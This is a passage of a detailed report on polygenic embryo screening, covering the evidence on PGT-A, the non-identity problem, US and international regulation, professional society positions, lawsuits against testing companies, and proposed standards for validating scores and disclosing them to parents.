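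Specialists still disagree about PGT-A. *Conflicting Conclusions in PGT-A* pooled 11 studies and found that births were 21% more likely per transfer with testing, but not significantly more likely per cycle or egg retrieval. *Real-world evidence shows no consensus on PGT-A effectiveness depending on outcome denominator*, which covered more than 130,000 births, also found that the result depends on which denominator researchers use. *Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Aneuploidy Versus Morphological Selection in Women Aged 35–42*, a small pilot trial, found more births with testing, but the difference could have been due to chance. In 2024, ASRM said it could not recommend routine use for all infertile patients. Some American patients have sued the companies that sell the test.

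Results for couples with repeated miscarriages also conflict, probably because researchers compared PGT-A with different alternatives. *PGT-A versus expectant management for fertile patients with recurrent pregnancy loss* compared fertile patients who had IVF and testing with similar patients who kept trying naturally. Within 12 months, 52% of the tested group and 82% of the others had conceived a pregnancy that led to a birth. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Aneuploidy Improves Cumulative Live Birth Rate*, found that testing raised the birth rate among 1,039 couples who were all having fertility treatment. For fertile couples, the delay and difficulty of IVF can outweigh whatever the test adds, and this applies equally to those who start IVF for a polygenic score.

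The outcome PGT-A predicts is known within about a year, yet clinics were using the test in almost half of American IVF cycles before the large trials reported. Polygenic scores are less accurate, and the outcomes they predict take decades to appear. But this history also helps defenders of polygenic screening, because much of the harm from PGT-A came from discarding embryos. If a clinic keeps every embryo and uses the scores only to decide the order of transfer, screening shouldn't much reduce a couple's total chance of having a child, as long as they are willing to keep trying.

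### Who does a faulty score wrong?

Suppose a company's score is faulty, a couple relies on it, and their daughter develops type 2 diabetes at 45. With an accurate score they would have transferred a different embryo, and she would never have existed. Her life is well worth living, so she can't say the error made her worse off. Many people believe an act is wrong only if it is bad for someone, yet some acts seem wrong even though they are bad for nobody who ever lives. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

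Parfit compared two imaginary medical programmes. One tests pregnant women for a condition that would disable the child, and treats it. The other finds women with a temporary condition that would disable any child they conceived now, and advises them to wait two months. Each would mean 1,000 fewer disabled children a year. Treatment helps particular children, while waiting leads to different children being born, but Parfit thought the programmes equally worthwhile. He proposed that if the same number of people will live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than those who would have lived instead. On that view, the company's error makes the world worse even though the daughter has no complaint. Savulescu reasons similarly when he says which child parents should have without claiming that selection benefits that child.

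David Boonin accepts that such acts wrong nobody, and argues that this conclusion is less implausible than any way of avoiding it. Seana Shiffrin argues instead that an act can harm people without leaving them worse off overall. In her example, a rich man drops gold bars from a plane as gifts, and one breaks a stranger's arm. The stranger is better off on balance but still has a complaint, because he never agreed to the injury. Similarly, the daughter might complain of her diabetes even though she is glad to be alive. But this reasoning doesn't support a case against sellers in particular, because every child will suffer some illness, including those whose parents used an accurate score or none at all.

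Caspar Hare's reply fits embryo screening better. He argues that parents can care about the health of their future child, whoever that turns out to be, just as a safety officer cares about next year's passengers without knowing who they are. A company that sells parents a faulty score fails to serve that concern, even if it leaves no particular child worse off.

The non-identity problem also undermines the companies' advertising. Astral Codex Ten raises the question of whether screening reduces someone's risk of breast cancer by 46%, or replaces that person with someone else whose risk is 46% lower. If a bad score harms no child because a different child would have existed, a good score benefits no child for the same reason. A seller who uses Parfit's argument to avoid blame for sick children therefore can't claim credit for healthy ones.

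Some complaints avoid the problem that choosing another embryo would have produced a different child. If a biopsy injures an embryo, the same child would have been healthy without the injury. The parents also existed before they bought the test. They may have paid thousands of dollars for a ranking no better than chance, gone through another egg retrieval because of it, or lost their only opportunity to have a child by setting aside a good embryo. They can complain of any of these within a few years, without showing that their child would have been better off.

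## Who decides whether these tests may be sold?

In the United States, no agency has to approve polygenic embryo screening before a company sells it. Several bodies each regulate part of the business. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) certifies laboratories, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, some states run their own checks, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices advertising. Britain, Germany and Japan instead limit the purposes for which clinics may test embryos, and those limits apply however accurate the test is.

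### American laboratories and the FDA's failed rule

An American laboratory that tests human samples for medical purposes needs a certificate under a 1988 law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA). Inspectors check the staff, the quality control and whether the laboratory accurately measures what it claims to. They don't check whether the result predicts a disease, so for polygenic screening the certificate covers the reading of the embryo's DNA, which laboratories do well, but not the prediction, which is less reliable.

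The FDA does examine predictions when it reviews a device. For years it claimed authority over laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs, makes and uses, but seldom enforced it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Laboratory-Developed Tests (LDTs)* (2025) describes several attempts to change this. In 2006 and 2007 the agency drafted guidance for tests whose results a doctor could not work out independently, which describes polygenic scores well, but it never finalised the guidance. In May 2024 it issued a binding rule for most laboratory-developed tests. The rule would have required laboratories to start reporting harmful errors after one year and to start submitting tests for pre-sale review after three and a half to four years.

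Laboratory and pathology groups sued, and in March 2025 a federal court in Texas annulled the rule. The court ruled that laboratory-developed tests are not devices under the law that gives the FDA its powers. The FDA didn't appeal, and in September 2025 it restored the old regulation. Genomic Prediction and Herasight, which have their own laboratories, therefore probably don't need FDA approval for scores they develop and use there.

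Other checks remain but leave gaps. New York State reviews some tests before laboratories may use them, and the review covers whether a test predicts the disease, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's guide *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA* (2026). Insurance companies ask similar questions before they pay for a test, but ASRM notes that insurance doesn't cover polygenic embryo screening, so insurers have no reason to evaluate it.

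### A company that only reads the file

Nucleus Genomics has a different defence, because it interprets data that another laboratory supplies. Astral Codex Ten described how, when Nucleus released its embryo software in 2025, a customer of Genomic Prediction could forward the raw file and get predictions of IQ and height, which Genomic Prediction itself didn't sell. TBPN Digest's *Nucleus Genomics launches embryo IQ and disease screening* (2025) summarises an interview with the founder, Kian Sadeghi, who thinks the service falls outside device rules because Nucleus does no sequencing, doesn't tell couples which embryo to implant, and regards height and IQ as traits rather than diagnoses.

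The Texas ruling gives Nucleus little direct help, since it concerns tests that one laboratory designs and uses. Nucleus needs to argue that its software is not a device, and that argument is weakest for disease scores. American law defines a device partly by whether the maker intends it for diagnosing or preventing disease, and parents use a diabetes score to avoid having a child with diabetes. Withholding a recommendation may not help either. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports medical decisions, but only if health professionals use it and can check the reasoning themselves, whereas Nucleus sells to parents.

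The argument is stronger for height and IQ, which are not diseases. But according to Arnold & Porter, the FDA judges intended use partly by how a company markets its software. A company that promises to "optimise" embryos for 14 IQ points will find it harder to argue that it only displays information. Sadeghi did not commit to what Nucleus would do if the FDA looked more closely.

Lawyers disagree about how settled the question is. Hogan Lovells' *LDTs, IVDs, RUOs, reagents, collection kits, and analytical software* describes a clearer division since the ruling between laboratory services and diagnostic software, with the software increasingly under the FDA. The Congressional Research Service lists the effect on medical software among the open issues. Arnold & Porter expects the FDA to enforce its remaining powers narrowly because the agency may fear another lawsuit. If so, Nucleus may avoid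 enforcement even if its legal argument is wrong.

The FTC's authority doesn't depend on any of this, because federal law bans deceptive advertising by laboratories and software companies alike. The FTC expects companies to have sound scientific evidence for health claims, but it acts after an advertisement has run, and its usual remedy is an order to stop. It regulates claims rather than products, so a company could lawfully sell a very weak score if it described the score honestly. The FTC doesn't appear to have acted against any seller of polygenic embryo scores. The decision against Nucleus in September 2026 came from the advertising industry's own National Advertising Division, which can refer an advertiser to the FTC.

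### New laws in 2026

In May 2026 Neal Dunn, a Republican congressman from Florida, introduced a bill that would declare that laboratory-developed tests are not devices and expand CLIA to cover them. CMS would take over the FDA's disputed role, and requirements for a test's validity and for monitoring after sale would be stronger. The bill could close the certification gap for companies with laboratories, but it might still not cover a company that only analyses files. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027. CMS has separately prepared a public request for comments on its laboratory rules.

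No state appears to have passed a law on polygenic scores for embryos, though some have passed or considered laws on related subjects. Inside Privacy's *Utah and South Dakota Enact Genetic Privacy Laws* reports that on 1 July South Dakota began regulating companies that sell genetic tests directly to consumers, while Utah restricted foreign adversaries' access to genetic data. A bill before the South Carolina General Assembly (2026) would ban altering an embryo's genes to change its sex, but it would not affect choosing among unaltered embryos.

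### What other countries allow

Tetsuya Ishii's *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* compares ten countries that have many IVF patients. All but the United States limit the purposes of embryo testing by law or guideline. The table adds Israel, which Raz, Halsband and colleagues (2025) compare with Germany and the United States in *The new frontier in assisted reproduction*.

| Country | Who sets the limits | Main permitted purposes of embryo testing | Polygenic scores |
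|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nobody; professional societies advise | No national legal limit | Allowed |
| United Kingdom | Parliament and a fertility regulator | Serious medical conditions, abnormal chromosomes, a tissue match for a sick sibling | Unlawful |
| Germany | Parliament; an ethics commission must approve | Serious genetic illness, or abnormalities that lead to stillbirth or miscarriage | Prohibited or probably so |
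| Israel | State guidelines for publicly funded tests | Genetic disease, a tissue match for a sick sibling | No explicit rule |
| Japan | The national society of obstetricians | Serious hereditary disease, or abnormalities that prevent pregnancy | Probably not permitted |

The British regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, considers polygenic scoring unlawful because it doesn't meet the legal criteria for testing an embryo and lacks scientific support. The law binds clinics but not their patients, so a couple can ask the clinic for their embryos' raw data and send it to an American company. The clinic still may not choose an embryo by its score, but the regulator can do little if the couple request a particular embryo without giving a reason.

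German law doesn't mention polygenic scores. Raz and colleagues say it prohibits them, while Ishii infers that it probably does. Ishii's inference is strong, because a slightly raised risk of heart disease is hardly a serious genetic illness. The German public is less strict than the law. Many secular Germans would allow testing for any genetic disease, though most Germans oppose selecting for traits.

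Israel has one of the world's highest rates of IVF, and the state pays for embryo tests for disease under specific guidelines. Raz and colleagues attribute the contrast with Germany to different ideas of responsibility, towards the embryo in Germany and towards the parents' freedom to decide in Israel. They add that Israel has no guidelines on polygenic screening but may soon have them.

Japan restricts embryo testing through the rules of the Japan Society of Obstetrics and Gynecology, not by statute. Its clinics performed about 455,000 IVF cycles in 2019, two and a half times as many as American clinics. To qualify for testing, a hereditary disease must severely impair daily life or threaten life before adulthood, and have no treatment or only a highly invasive one. Type 2 diabetes that begins at 50 would meet none of these criteria.

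### Would European product law cover the scores?

The European Union lets member states decide what clinics may test embryos for, but it regulates the tests as products. Its diagnostics regulation covers laboratory kits and software, including tests for predisposition to disease. Genetic tests fall in the second-highest of four risk classes, so an independent body must assess them before sale. The regulation also applies to companies that sell diagnostic services online to people in the EU, even if their laboratories are in the United States.

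A disease score for embryos therefore seems to need independent assessment, although no court appears to have ruled on one. It is less clear whether an IQ or height score does, because neither trait is a medical condition. As in the United States, the law may make disease scores harder to sell than IQ scores, even though disease scores are better supported.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, such as managing risks and checking data quality. A system can be high-risk because its use is on a list that includes hiring and policing, or because it is a product that needs independent assessment under another EU law. Embryo selection is not on the list. A disease score would be high-risk because it would need independent assessment under the diagnostics regulation, but a score for IQ alone probably wouldn't be.

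A polygenic score may not count as AI under the EU AI Act. The definition covers systems that infer from data how to produce predictions, which could include scores whose weights were fitted by machine learning. But the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some long-established methods and give linear regression as an example. A seller could argue that its weighted sum belongs with those methods, though this would fit poorly with advertisements that call the product AI.

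In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties for AI to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month. The later date is for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, so it would apply to a disease score. The delay changes little for embryo screening because the diagnostics regulation has applied to new tests since 2022. Even if a seller passed every European product check, German clinics could still be barred from acting on its score.

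### What the professional societies say

ASRM (2025), the main American society for fertility doctors, announced on 8 December 2025 that polygenic embryo screening is not ready for clinical practice and that clinics should not offer it. It would allow the test only in research supervised by an ethics board. Its ethics committee argues that nobody has shown the test to be useful, that scores work worse for many populations, and that parents may reject embryos they need. It also does not consider selection for height or intelligence part of reproductive medicine.

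The committee gives a good example of how relative risk misleads. For parents of European ancestry, screening might cut a child's risk of type 1 diabetes by 35%, but only about 0.34% of Americans have the disease, so the absolute reduction is 0.12 percentage points. About 830 couples would have to screen to prevent one case. The committee's claim that polygenic scores account for only 5–10% of clinical variation is weaker. Companies now report scores that account for more than 20% of liability for type 2 diabetes, and the sibling tests support their reports.

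The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics reached the same conclusion on narrower grounds. Its statement, *Clinical utility of polygenic risk scores for embryo selection* (Grebe, Khushf and colleagues, 2024), leaves aside the social and ethical questions. Grebe and colleagues accept sibling studies as the strongest evidence available without a clinical trial, but they share the doubts described earlier about changing environments and parents' behaviour. They think a trial that followed children into old age would be so hard to run that the difficulty may be reason enough not to offer the test. No seller could meet this standard within its founders' working lives, and it is severe for couples who already have embryos to choose among.

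The European Society of Human Genetics went further in 2022 and called the practice unproven and unethical. Europe's main society for reproductive medicine supports that position. The large sibling tests of 2025 found that disease scores do tell siblings apart, which weakens one of the geneticists' arguments. Live Action News, a website that opposes abortion, quotes the society's Francesca Forzano as saying there is no evidence that scores help a couple choose between embryos, because people in one family vary so little genetically.

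None of these statements has the force of law. The American geneticists call adherence to theirs "completely voluntary", and ASRM says its report is not meant to be the only approved standard of practice. Six months after ASRM's announcement, the largest IVF practice in Hawaii began offering Nucleus Genomics' embryo analysis, according to the company's *Fertility Institute of Hawaii Joins Nucleus IVF+ Network* (2026). Grebe and colleagues warn patients not to assume that doctors have vetted a test just because a laboratory sells it.

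The statements matter more in court, because a judge or jury in a malpractice case asks what a competent doctor would have done, and a society's advice is evidence of that. Raz and colleagues suggest that American doctors may offer new tests because they fear lawsuits for withholding the best available screening. ASRM's opinion gives a clinic a good defense for not offering the test and makes offering it harder to defend.

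Governments can also give a professional society's rules more weight. Tennessee now certifies fertility clinics only if they belong to the Society for Assisted Reproductive Technology, an organisation allied with ASRM. If that society required its members to follow the opinion on polygenic screening, the opinion would in effect bind Tennessee's clinics. In Japan, the obstetricians' society already sets the rules for the whole country.

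### Embryo tests in court

No customer appears to have sued over a polygenic embryo score, although a plaintiffs' law firm has announced a *Nucleus and Orchid Embryo Testing Investigation*. The American lawsuits over PGT-A, the older test for abnormal chromosomes, are the best guide to how such a case might go. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, the patients allege that companies sold them the test without disclosing that it was unproven and could misdiagnose or damage embryos. One proposed class action, *Anderson et al v. Genomic Prediction, Inc. et al*, is against a company that also sells polygenic scores.

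Federal judges have disagreed about whether such cases can go forward.

| Date | Court and company | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | California, an embryo-testing company | Dismissed because the claims were not specific enough |
| September 2025 | Delaware, Ovation Fertility | Dismissed because no patient alleged a failed or medically compromised pregnancy |
| February 2026 | Illinois, Reproductive Genetic Innovations | Warranty, fraud and consumer-fraud claims may proceed |
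| June 2026 | Colorado, CCRM | Dismissed because the patients lacked standing |

Mealey's *False Advertising Suit Against IVF Embryo-Testing Company Dismissed* (2025) reports the California ruling, Bloomberg Law's *Ovation Fertility Defeats Deceptive Genetic Test Marketing Suit* (2025) reports the Delaware ruling, and Bloomberg Tax's *Fertility Patient Advances Bulk of Genetic Testing False-Ad Suit* (2026) reports the Illinois ruling. Curley's *IVF Patients Say Natera Profited Off Ineffective Embryo Tests* (2026) reports that in June 2026 patients filed a proposed class action against Natera, another large testing company.

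The Colorado case, *Tyman v. CCRM Parent Holdings, Inc*, was decided on standing, the requirement that a person suing in federal court must have suffered a concrete injury. The patients said that the company had misled them about how well PGT-A works. *Fertility Chain Beats Suit Alleging Bogus Embryo Test Claims* (Capriel, 2026) reports that the judge found none of them claimed that their own test was inaccurate or had caused a miscarriage or failed pregnancy. Quinn Emanuel (2026), the law firm that won the case, adds that they also didn't allege that their tests fell below the applicable standard of care. The judge left them free to file again.

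The patients asked the judge to reconsider, arguing that the way the test works made the burden "scientifically and practically impossible to satisfy," according to Mealey's *Women Ask Judge To Reconsider Order Dismissing Suit Alleging Faulty Embryo Tests* (2026). They have a point, since discarded embryos can't reveal the test's mistakes. The company replied in August that the patients had not met the high bar for reopening a case.

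The same reasoning would be even harder on buyers of polygenic scores, who would have to wait decades for any sign that their result was wrong. But because a claim such as a gain of 14 IQ points describes an average, experts can test it on thousands of adult siblings without knowing how any customer's child turned out. Customers could then argue that they were injured on the day they paid, because the score was worth less than the company said. State courts may be more open to that argument, since the federal rule on standing doesn't bind them.

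### Ban, restrict, regulate or leave it to parents

Supporters of a ban argue that the main harms fall on people who never agreed to the purchase. Ishii fears that parents will come to treat children as products and that traits they select against will carry more stigma. He also warns that parents who put too much faith in a score may neglect the diet, teaching and encouragement that the predicted outcome depends on, or may impose a regime that their teenager resents. Honest advertising wouldn't prevent these harms. Some American conservatives also object, and the Heritage Foundation's *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening* points to a growing list of traits for sale. Bans are workable, since several countries already limit embryo testing to serious conditions.

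One argument against a ban is that couples with several embryos must choose one anyway, so a ban would only make them choose without the scores. Ishii concedes that it is hard to predict whether stigma and eugenic thinking will spread. People can also get around a national ban, as the British example shows, and wealthy patients can travel. Nucleus's partner clinic in Hawaii treats many patients from abroad.

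As a later compromise, Ishii would let parents screen for serious late-onset diseases that have no good treatment. Germany and Italy have already loosened their rules in this way, from banning all embryo testing to allowing it for severe genetic disease. ASRM already accepts tests for single-gene conditions that appear in adulthood, and Ishii thinks the same reasoning could justify polygenic tests. He would have parents tell their children how they were selected and offer them counselling and their scores.

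Screening doesn't always help most with the most severe diseases. A rule based on severity would probably allow screening for schizophrenia and forbid it for type 2 diabetes, where the absolute reduction in risk could be ten times larger. Limiting the test to families with an affected parent or child would make more sense, because their absolute benefit is larger and the rule would resemble the existing one for single-gene disorders.

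Some people want to regulate the scores as medical tests, which companies could sell once they had proved their claims. In Live Science, Daphne Martschenko and Sam Trejo argue for regulation and invoke the film *Gattaca*, whose society divides people into genetic haves and have-nots. The FDA could follow the model of the category it created in 2018 for tests of inherited cancer risk, which companies may sell if they meet special conditions on accuracy and labelling. A similar category for embryo scores would force sellers to show their evidence to a regulator who could refuse permission to sell. Complying would cost money, which favours the largest companies, and reviewers would struggle to keep up with models that change every year. The category would do little about unequal access or pressure on parents, and without a new law it might not cover IQ scores at all.

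Defenders of parental choice reply that the decision belongs to the family. "But it's not their choice to make. It's yours," Sadeghi tells customers, in a remark Scientific American quotes critically. Schleede, apparently speaking for Herasight, makes a more modest case to WAER (2026), a public radio station, saying risk-averse people come because they don't want to "simply roll the dice". Parents already make far larger genetic choices when they choose a partner or an egg donor, and no agency reviews those. If a couple understand that they are paying thousands of dollars for a small average gain, it is hard to say why a regulator should overrule them.

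That argument is strong for couples who already need IVF, but it assumes that they get accurate information. The industry panel that reviews the advertisements can't issue fines, the FTC apparently hasn't intervened, and some federal judges dismiss suits by customers who can't show that their own test failed. Defenders of choice therefore need an enforcer as much as supporters of regulation do, and that enforcer would have to check the companies' numbers before parents act on them.

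## What should be proved and disclosed before an embryo ranking is sold?

A regulator who wanted to check the companies' numbers could start from existing guidance. Geneticists, medical statisticians and machine-learning researchers have each written a checklist of what developers should publish about a predictive model. The American societies for medical genetics and reproductive medicine have added conditions for polygenic embryo screening. But the checklists cover only reporting, and the societies ask for proof without saying how much would be enough.

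### What the existing standards ask for

*Improving reporting standards for polygenic scores in risk prediction studies* (Wand, Lambert and colleagues, 2021) lists 22 things that a study of a polygenic score should report. They include the ancestry of everyone whose data went into the score, the period that the predicted risk covers, and the score's calibration. Researchers should test the score on people whose data were not used to build it, and publish the weights so that anyone can calculate it. About 40% of 231 publications lacked the information needed to calculate the score for new people, according to the PHG Foundation's *Bringing order to polygenic score reporting*.

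The 22 items in Wand and colleagues' reporting standard do not include a score's accuracy between siblings, which matters most for embryos. They also say the standard does not cover clinical utility or the commercial restrictions that let a company keep its score secret.

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a broader checklist, with 27 items for every kind of medical prediction model. It applies to regression and machine learning alike, so it covers a polygenic score whether or not the seller calls it AI. Its items include confidence intervals in important subgroups, the source of funding, and the results of any update to the model. Under the checklist, researchers should also describe the model fully enough for outsiders to run it, by publishing a formula or code or by providing an online interface. An interface could let others test a company's predictions while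 its weights stay secret. But the checklist doesn't measure quality, so a company could follow every item and report a useless score.

Model cards are shorter, at one or two pages. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed them as labels for machine-learning models, listing the version, intended uses, uses to avoid and results for different groups of people. A card for an embryo score might warn couples not to use the score to decide whether to discard an embryo. But the developer writes the card and may leave out proprietary methods and most details of the training data. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) notes that a card's accuracy depends on its creator's honesty.

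AI developers tend to disclose what is easy to report. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards from a popular model-sharing site. More than 90 described the model's design and how the developers measured its performance, but few described its limitations in any depth. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research that found a significant gap between the performance developers claimed and the performance independent users got.

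The medical societies want more than reporting. Grebe and colleagues, writing for the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, want evidence that screening reduces disease before clinics offer it. They also want laboratories to first adopt the standards for adult polygenic scores, include tests for single-gene disorders, and report how accurately they read embryos' DNA. ASRM would permit clinical use only after researchers address safety, efficacy, ethical and social concerns, and it wants guidelines on how many IVF cycles patients should attempt. It doesn't say what evidence would settle these concerns, so a company can't know when it has done enough and opponents can always ask for more.

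### Tests before sale

A test result applies only to the model that the evaluator tested. Capalbo and colleagues calculate that if a score improved from explaining 5% of the variance to 10%, the embryo originally ranked first among five would stay first only 54% of the time. A company should therefore fix the weights, the starting risks, the ancestry adjustment and any health index before the test, and print the version number on every customer's report. Each update would need a new test. The evaluator should also limit the number of attempts and regularly add new families, so that a company can't keep adjusting its score until it does well on one particular set of families.

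The data used to build the score must not include anyone from the test families. Leaving out only the people being tested isn't enough, because a brother in the training data carries many of the same variants as his sister in the test. Companies often use published association studies that pool many databases, so they would have to list every database and exclude the test families from all of them. Tests outside UK Biobank would make overlap less likely. Capalbo and colleagues want them for another reason, to include more families of non-European and mixed ancestry.

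The test also needs enough families. With the breast cancer score used earlier, a woman who has had breast cancer should have a higher score than her unaffected sister about 59% of the time if the score keeps its full effect within families, and about 55% if it keeps half. To have an 80% chance of telling these cases apart, an evaluator would need about 900 pairs of sisters in which only one has had breast cancer. Methods that estimate the parents' scores would need fewer. If there are too few families to test a disease score, the company should leave that disease out of the ranking.

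The checklists ask for results by ancestry, but a company can satisfy them with a figure from a tiny sample. For example, Herasight's cognitive score kept 88% of its correlation among 42 South Asian children. A better rule would make companies calculate the gain they promise from the lower end of the 95% interval. Here that is about 8%, so Herasight could promise South Asian couples almost nothing until it had tested more children. The rule would give companies a reason to recruit the families they now leave out.

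To calibrate the predictions, the evaluator should take the starting risk from national disease statistics, because UK Biobank volunteers are healthier than average. Sibling records can then show whether the company's predicted differences are the right size. If the company predicts a risk difference of three percentage points between the higher-scored and lower-scored siblings in a group of pairs, and the real difference is 1.5 points, the company should roughly halve the differences it reports to parents.

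The evaluator should be independent, hold the test data itself and publish every result, including failures. It should also run the comparison proposed earlier, in which several companies rank the same DNA files. Files from adult siblings would work as well as files from embryos. If the rankings differed, parents would see how much the order depends on the company they choose, though not which company was right.

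These tests don't need a minimum accuracy, because even a weak score can help couples choose among similar embryos. The company should have to show that its score predicts differences between siblings at all, and it should advertise only the gain the evaluator measured.

### Evidence that does not take sixty years

Sibling tests can't show whether children born after screening are healthier. A trial could test this using outcomes that appear much sooner than heart disease. The table gives the size of trial needed for an 80% chance of detecting each difference, if researchers randomly assign which couples use the scores. The last two rows use the gains expected from choosing among five embryos, and assume that the scores work as well in children as in adults.

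| Outcome | Difference to detect | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 diabetes, average families | 0.34% against 0.22% | about 30,000 children |
| Type 1 diabetes, families with a 5% risk | 5% against 2.7% | about 1,100 children |
| Birth of a child | 80% against 75% | about 1,100 women |
| IQ | 5.4 points | about 120 children |
| Height | 3.2 cm | about 60 children |

Grebe and colleagues suggest type 1 diabetes as the disease to study in a trial of about ten years, because it often starts in childhood. The trial would be practical only in high-risk families. Capalbo and colleagues report Genomic Prediction's estimate that, in one such group, choosing the lower-scored of two siblings would have cut the risk by 45%. Many cases begin after the age of ten, so a ten-year trial would need more children than the table indicates. Grebe and colleagues add that the disease is becoming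 more common worldwide, probably because the environment is changing, so a score that worked in the trial might work less well a decade later. A successful trial would also be weak evidence for screening against other diseases, because type 1 diabetes scores are unusually accurate.

A trial that measured births would be more useful to patients now. Researchers could offer scores to half of a group of couples already having PGT-A, then count births per woman, discarded embryos, extra egg retrievals and couples who transferred no embryo. The trial would need nearly twice as many women as the Chinese PGT-A trial. Capalbo and colleagues call for urgent research on whether ranking embryos by score lowers birth rates. They found only one conference abstract on the question, and it suggested no effect.

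Clinics may already have data that could help show whether choosing embryos by disease score affects the chance of a birth. Herasight's method reconstructs embryo genomes from ordinary PGT-A files, and clinics know which of those embryos led to births. With the parents' consent and DNA, researchers could score embryos that doctors transferred without any polygenic information. They could then check whether embryos with better disease scores tended to look better or worse under the microscope, and whether they led to births more or less often. If the scores are unrelated to both, parents who follow them will often pass over the best-looking embryo.

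The quickest trials would test predictions of height and IQ, but ASRM says clinics should not select for any trait unrelated to health. An ethics board that followed ASRM would probably reject these trials, even though companies can legally sell both predictions in the United States. A board that approved one would have to weigh the interests of the children, whose height or IQ would be measured as they grew up to test a product their parents had bought.

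### Registries and their privacy cost

A registry would record each child born after screening, along with the model version and predicted risks, and then follow the child's health. Buyers are richer than average, so comparing their children with everyone else's would mislead. Comparing predicted with actual disease rates among the registered children avoids that problem, and large errors could be detected with few children. If children with a predicted risk of 10% really had a risk of 20%, fewer than 100 of them would be enough for a good chance of noticing. Researchers would still have to wait until the children reached the age at which the disease appears.

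Gathering this knowledge would reduce the children's privacy, and they can't consent at birth. According to Capalbo and colleagues, ethicists generally think collecting predictive genetic information about a child violates the child's right not to know, unless it serves a clear medical interest. A registry would also hold information about the parents and siblings. ASRM worries that families may see later-born children as less healthy if parents transferred the embryos in order of predicted risk. A leak could reveal that order to the siblings or to an employer.

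Storing less data would reduce the harm from a leak. The predicted risks and the score's version number are enough to check whether the predictions came true. Keeping whole genomes would let researchers test newer scores on the same children, but a person can't replace a leaked genome. A public body could hold the records under codes instead of names, release only group results, and ask each child at 18 whether to stay in. Some would leave, and those unhappy about being selected might be more likely to, which would make the registry less representative. They should still have that choice, because their parents joined the study for them.

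### A specimen statement

Suppose a couple of European ancestry have five embryos with normal chromosomes, and the disease affects 5% of people. The company's score explains 10% of liability, with a range of 5% to 15% in the sibling test. Other companies' scores predict the disease equally well, and their differences between siblings correlate at 0.8 with this company's. This example is invented, but the risks come from the liability model used earlier.

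> Most children will never develop this disease, whichever embryo you choose. If 1,000 couples with your results each picked an embryo at random, about 50 of their children would develop it during their lives. If they all had a child from embryo A, about 27 would, but we are not sure how accurate the score is, and the number could be as low as 21 or as high as 34. The number is about 31 for embryo B, 45 for C, 63 for D and 86 for E. Some transfers fail, and couples then use the next embryo. Allowing for that, about 31 children of couples who follow this ranking would develop the disease, so it prevents one case for about every 50 couples. The chance that another company's equally good score would rank an embryo ahead of A is 39% for B, 18% for C, 5% for D and 1% for E. We consider A and B tied, and your doctor can tell you which is more likely to lead to a birth. An independent laboratory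 tested version 4.2 of this score, the version used for your results, on adult siblings of European ancestry. If either of you has ancestors from elsewhere, we need to know, because these numbers may be wrong for you. Nobody knows how common this disease will be when your child is 60, how well doctors will treat it, or whether the score will still work, and no child chosen with this score is old enough to show us. The score leaves out rare variants and does not measure the risk of other diseases. We advise you not to discard any embryo because of this result.

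In a population where the score is a quarter as accurate as it is for people of European ancestry, roughly the average for African ancestry, the same five scores would give 39 children in 1,000 for embryo A and 68 for embryo E. The embryos would rank in the same order, but the difference between the best and worst would be about half as large. A company that gave a couple from this population the European numbers would be making a false claim about the size of the benefit.

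Grebe and colleagues want reports to include the percentile, the relative and absolute risks, a graph, and a description of the disease. The graph and the description would help. The specimen leaves out percentiles because parents can mistake them for risks, and the relative reduction of about 47% because it adds nothing for anyone who knows that 50 cases become 27. A counsellor can check the average benefit without the company's help by using Capalbo and colleagues' free online calculator, which takes the number of embryos, the score's accuracy, how common the disease is, and the parents' own scores and health.

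### Who would check, and who would pay

Parents can't tell a good embryo ranking from a bad one, so regulators can't rely on complaints to find faulty scores, as they often do with other products. Somebody has to check the predictions before sale. In the United States, Congress could give that job to the FDA or CMS, but the law would have to cover companies that only analyse genetic data files. The regulator could appoint a university or public institute with access to sibling data to run the tests, and refuse to let a company sell a score until the results were public.

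After sale, the regulator could rerun a random sample of customers' files with the approved version and compare the results. It could also require advertisements to use the same numbers as the disclosure statement, so that a company could not advertise "50% lower risk" while its report says "50 in 1,000 becomes 27". Counsellors also need to be independent. Grebe and colleagues note that most IVF clinics rely on counsellors employed by the testing laboratories, and they would prefer a third party.

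Companies should pay for the evaluation through the regulator, because a company that hires its own evaluator can choose a lenient one. If the tests cost each company $500,000 a year, a seller with 300 customers would have to charge each couple about $1,700 more, and one with 3,000 about $170 more. A fee based on sales would spread the cost more fairly, with public money covering the shortfall while the industry is small. Capalbo and colleagues argue against public funding of the screening while its benefits are in dispute. Public funding of the evaluation is easier to justify, because the public learns something even if the screening doesn't work.

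No country's checks would cover every buyer. Australian guidelines recommend embryo testing only for serious genetic conditions, but Polyakov points out that couples there can send samples or data overseas. An evaluator that published its results would at least help those couples choose among foreign sellers.

### Objections

Small companies will object that rules like these protect the sellers already in the market. Basing the fee on sales would reduce a newcomer's costs, but it would still have to wait for its results before earning anything. The objection is fair, but incumbents also have an advantage without such rules, because buyers who can't compare accuracy tend to pick the company that advertises most. A shared test could let a university group show that its free score was as good as an expensive one. Slower updates to scores would do little harm to patients, because even a much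 better score would lower the chosen embryo's risk only slightly.

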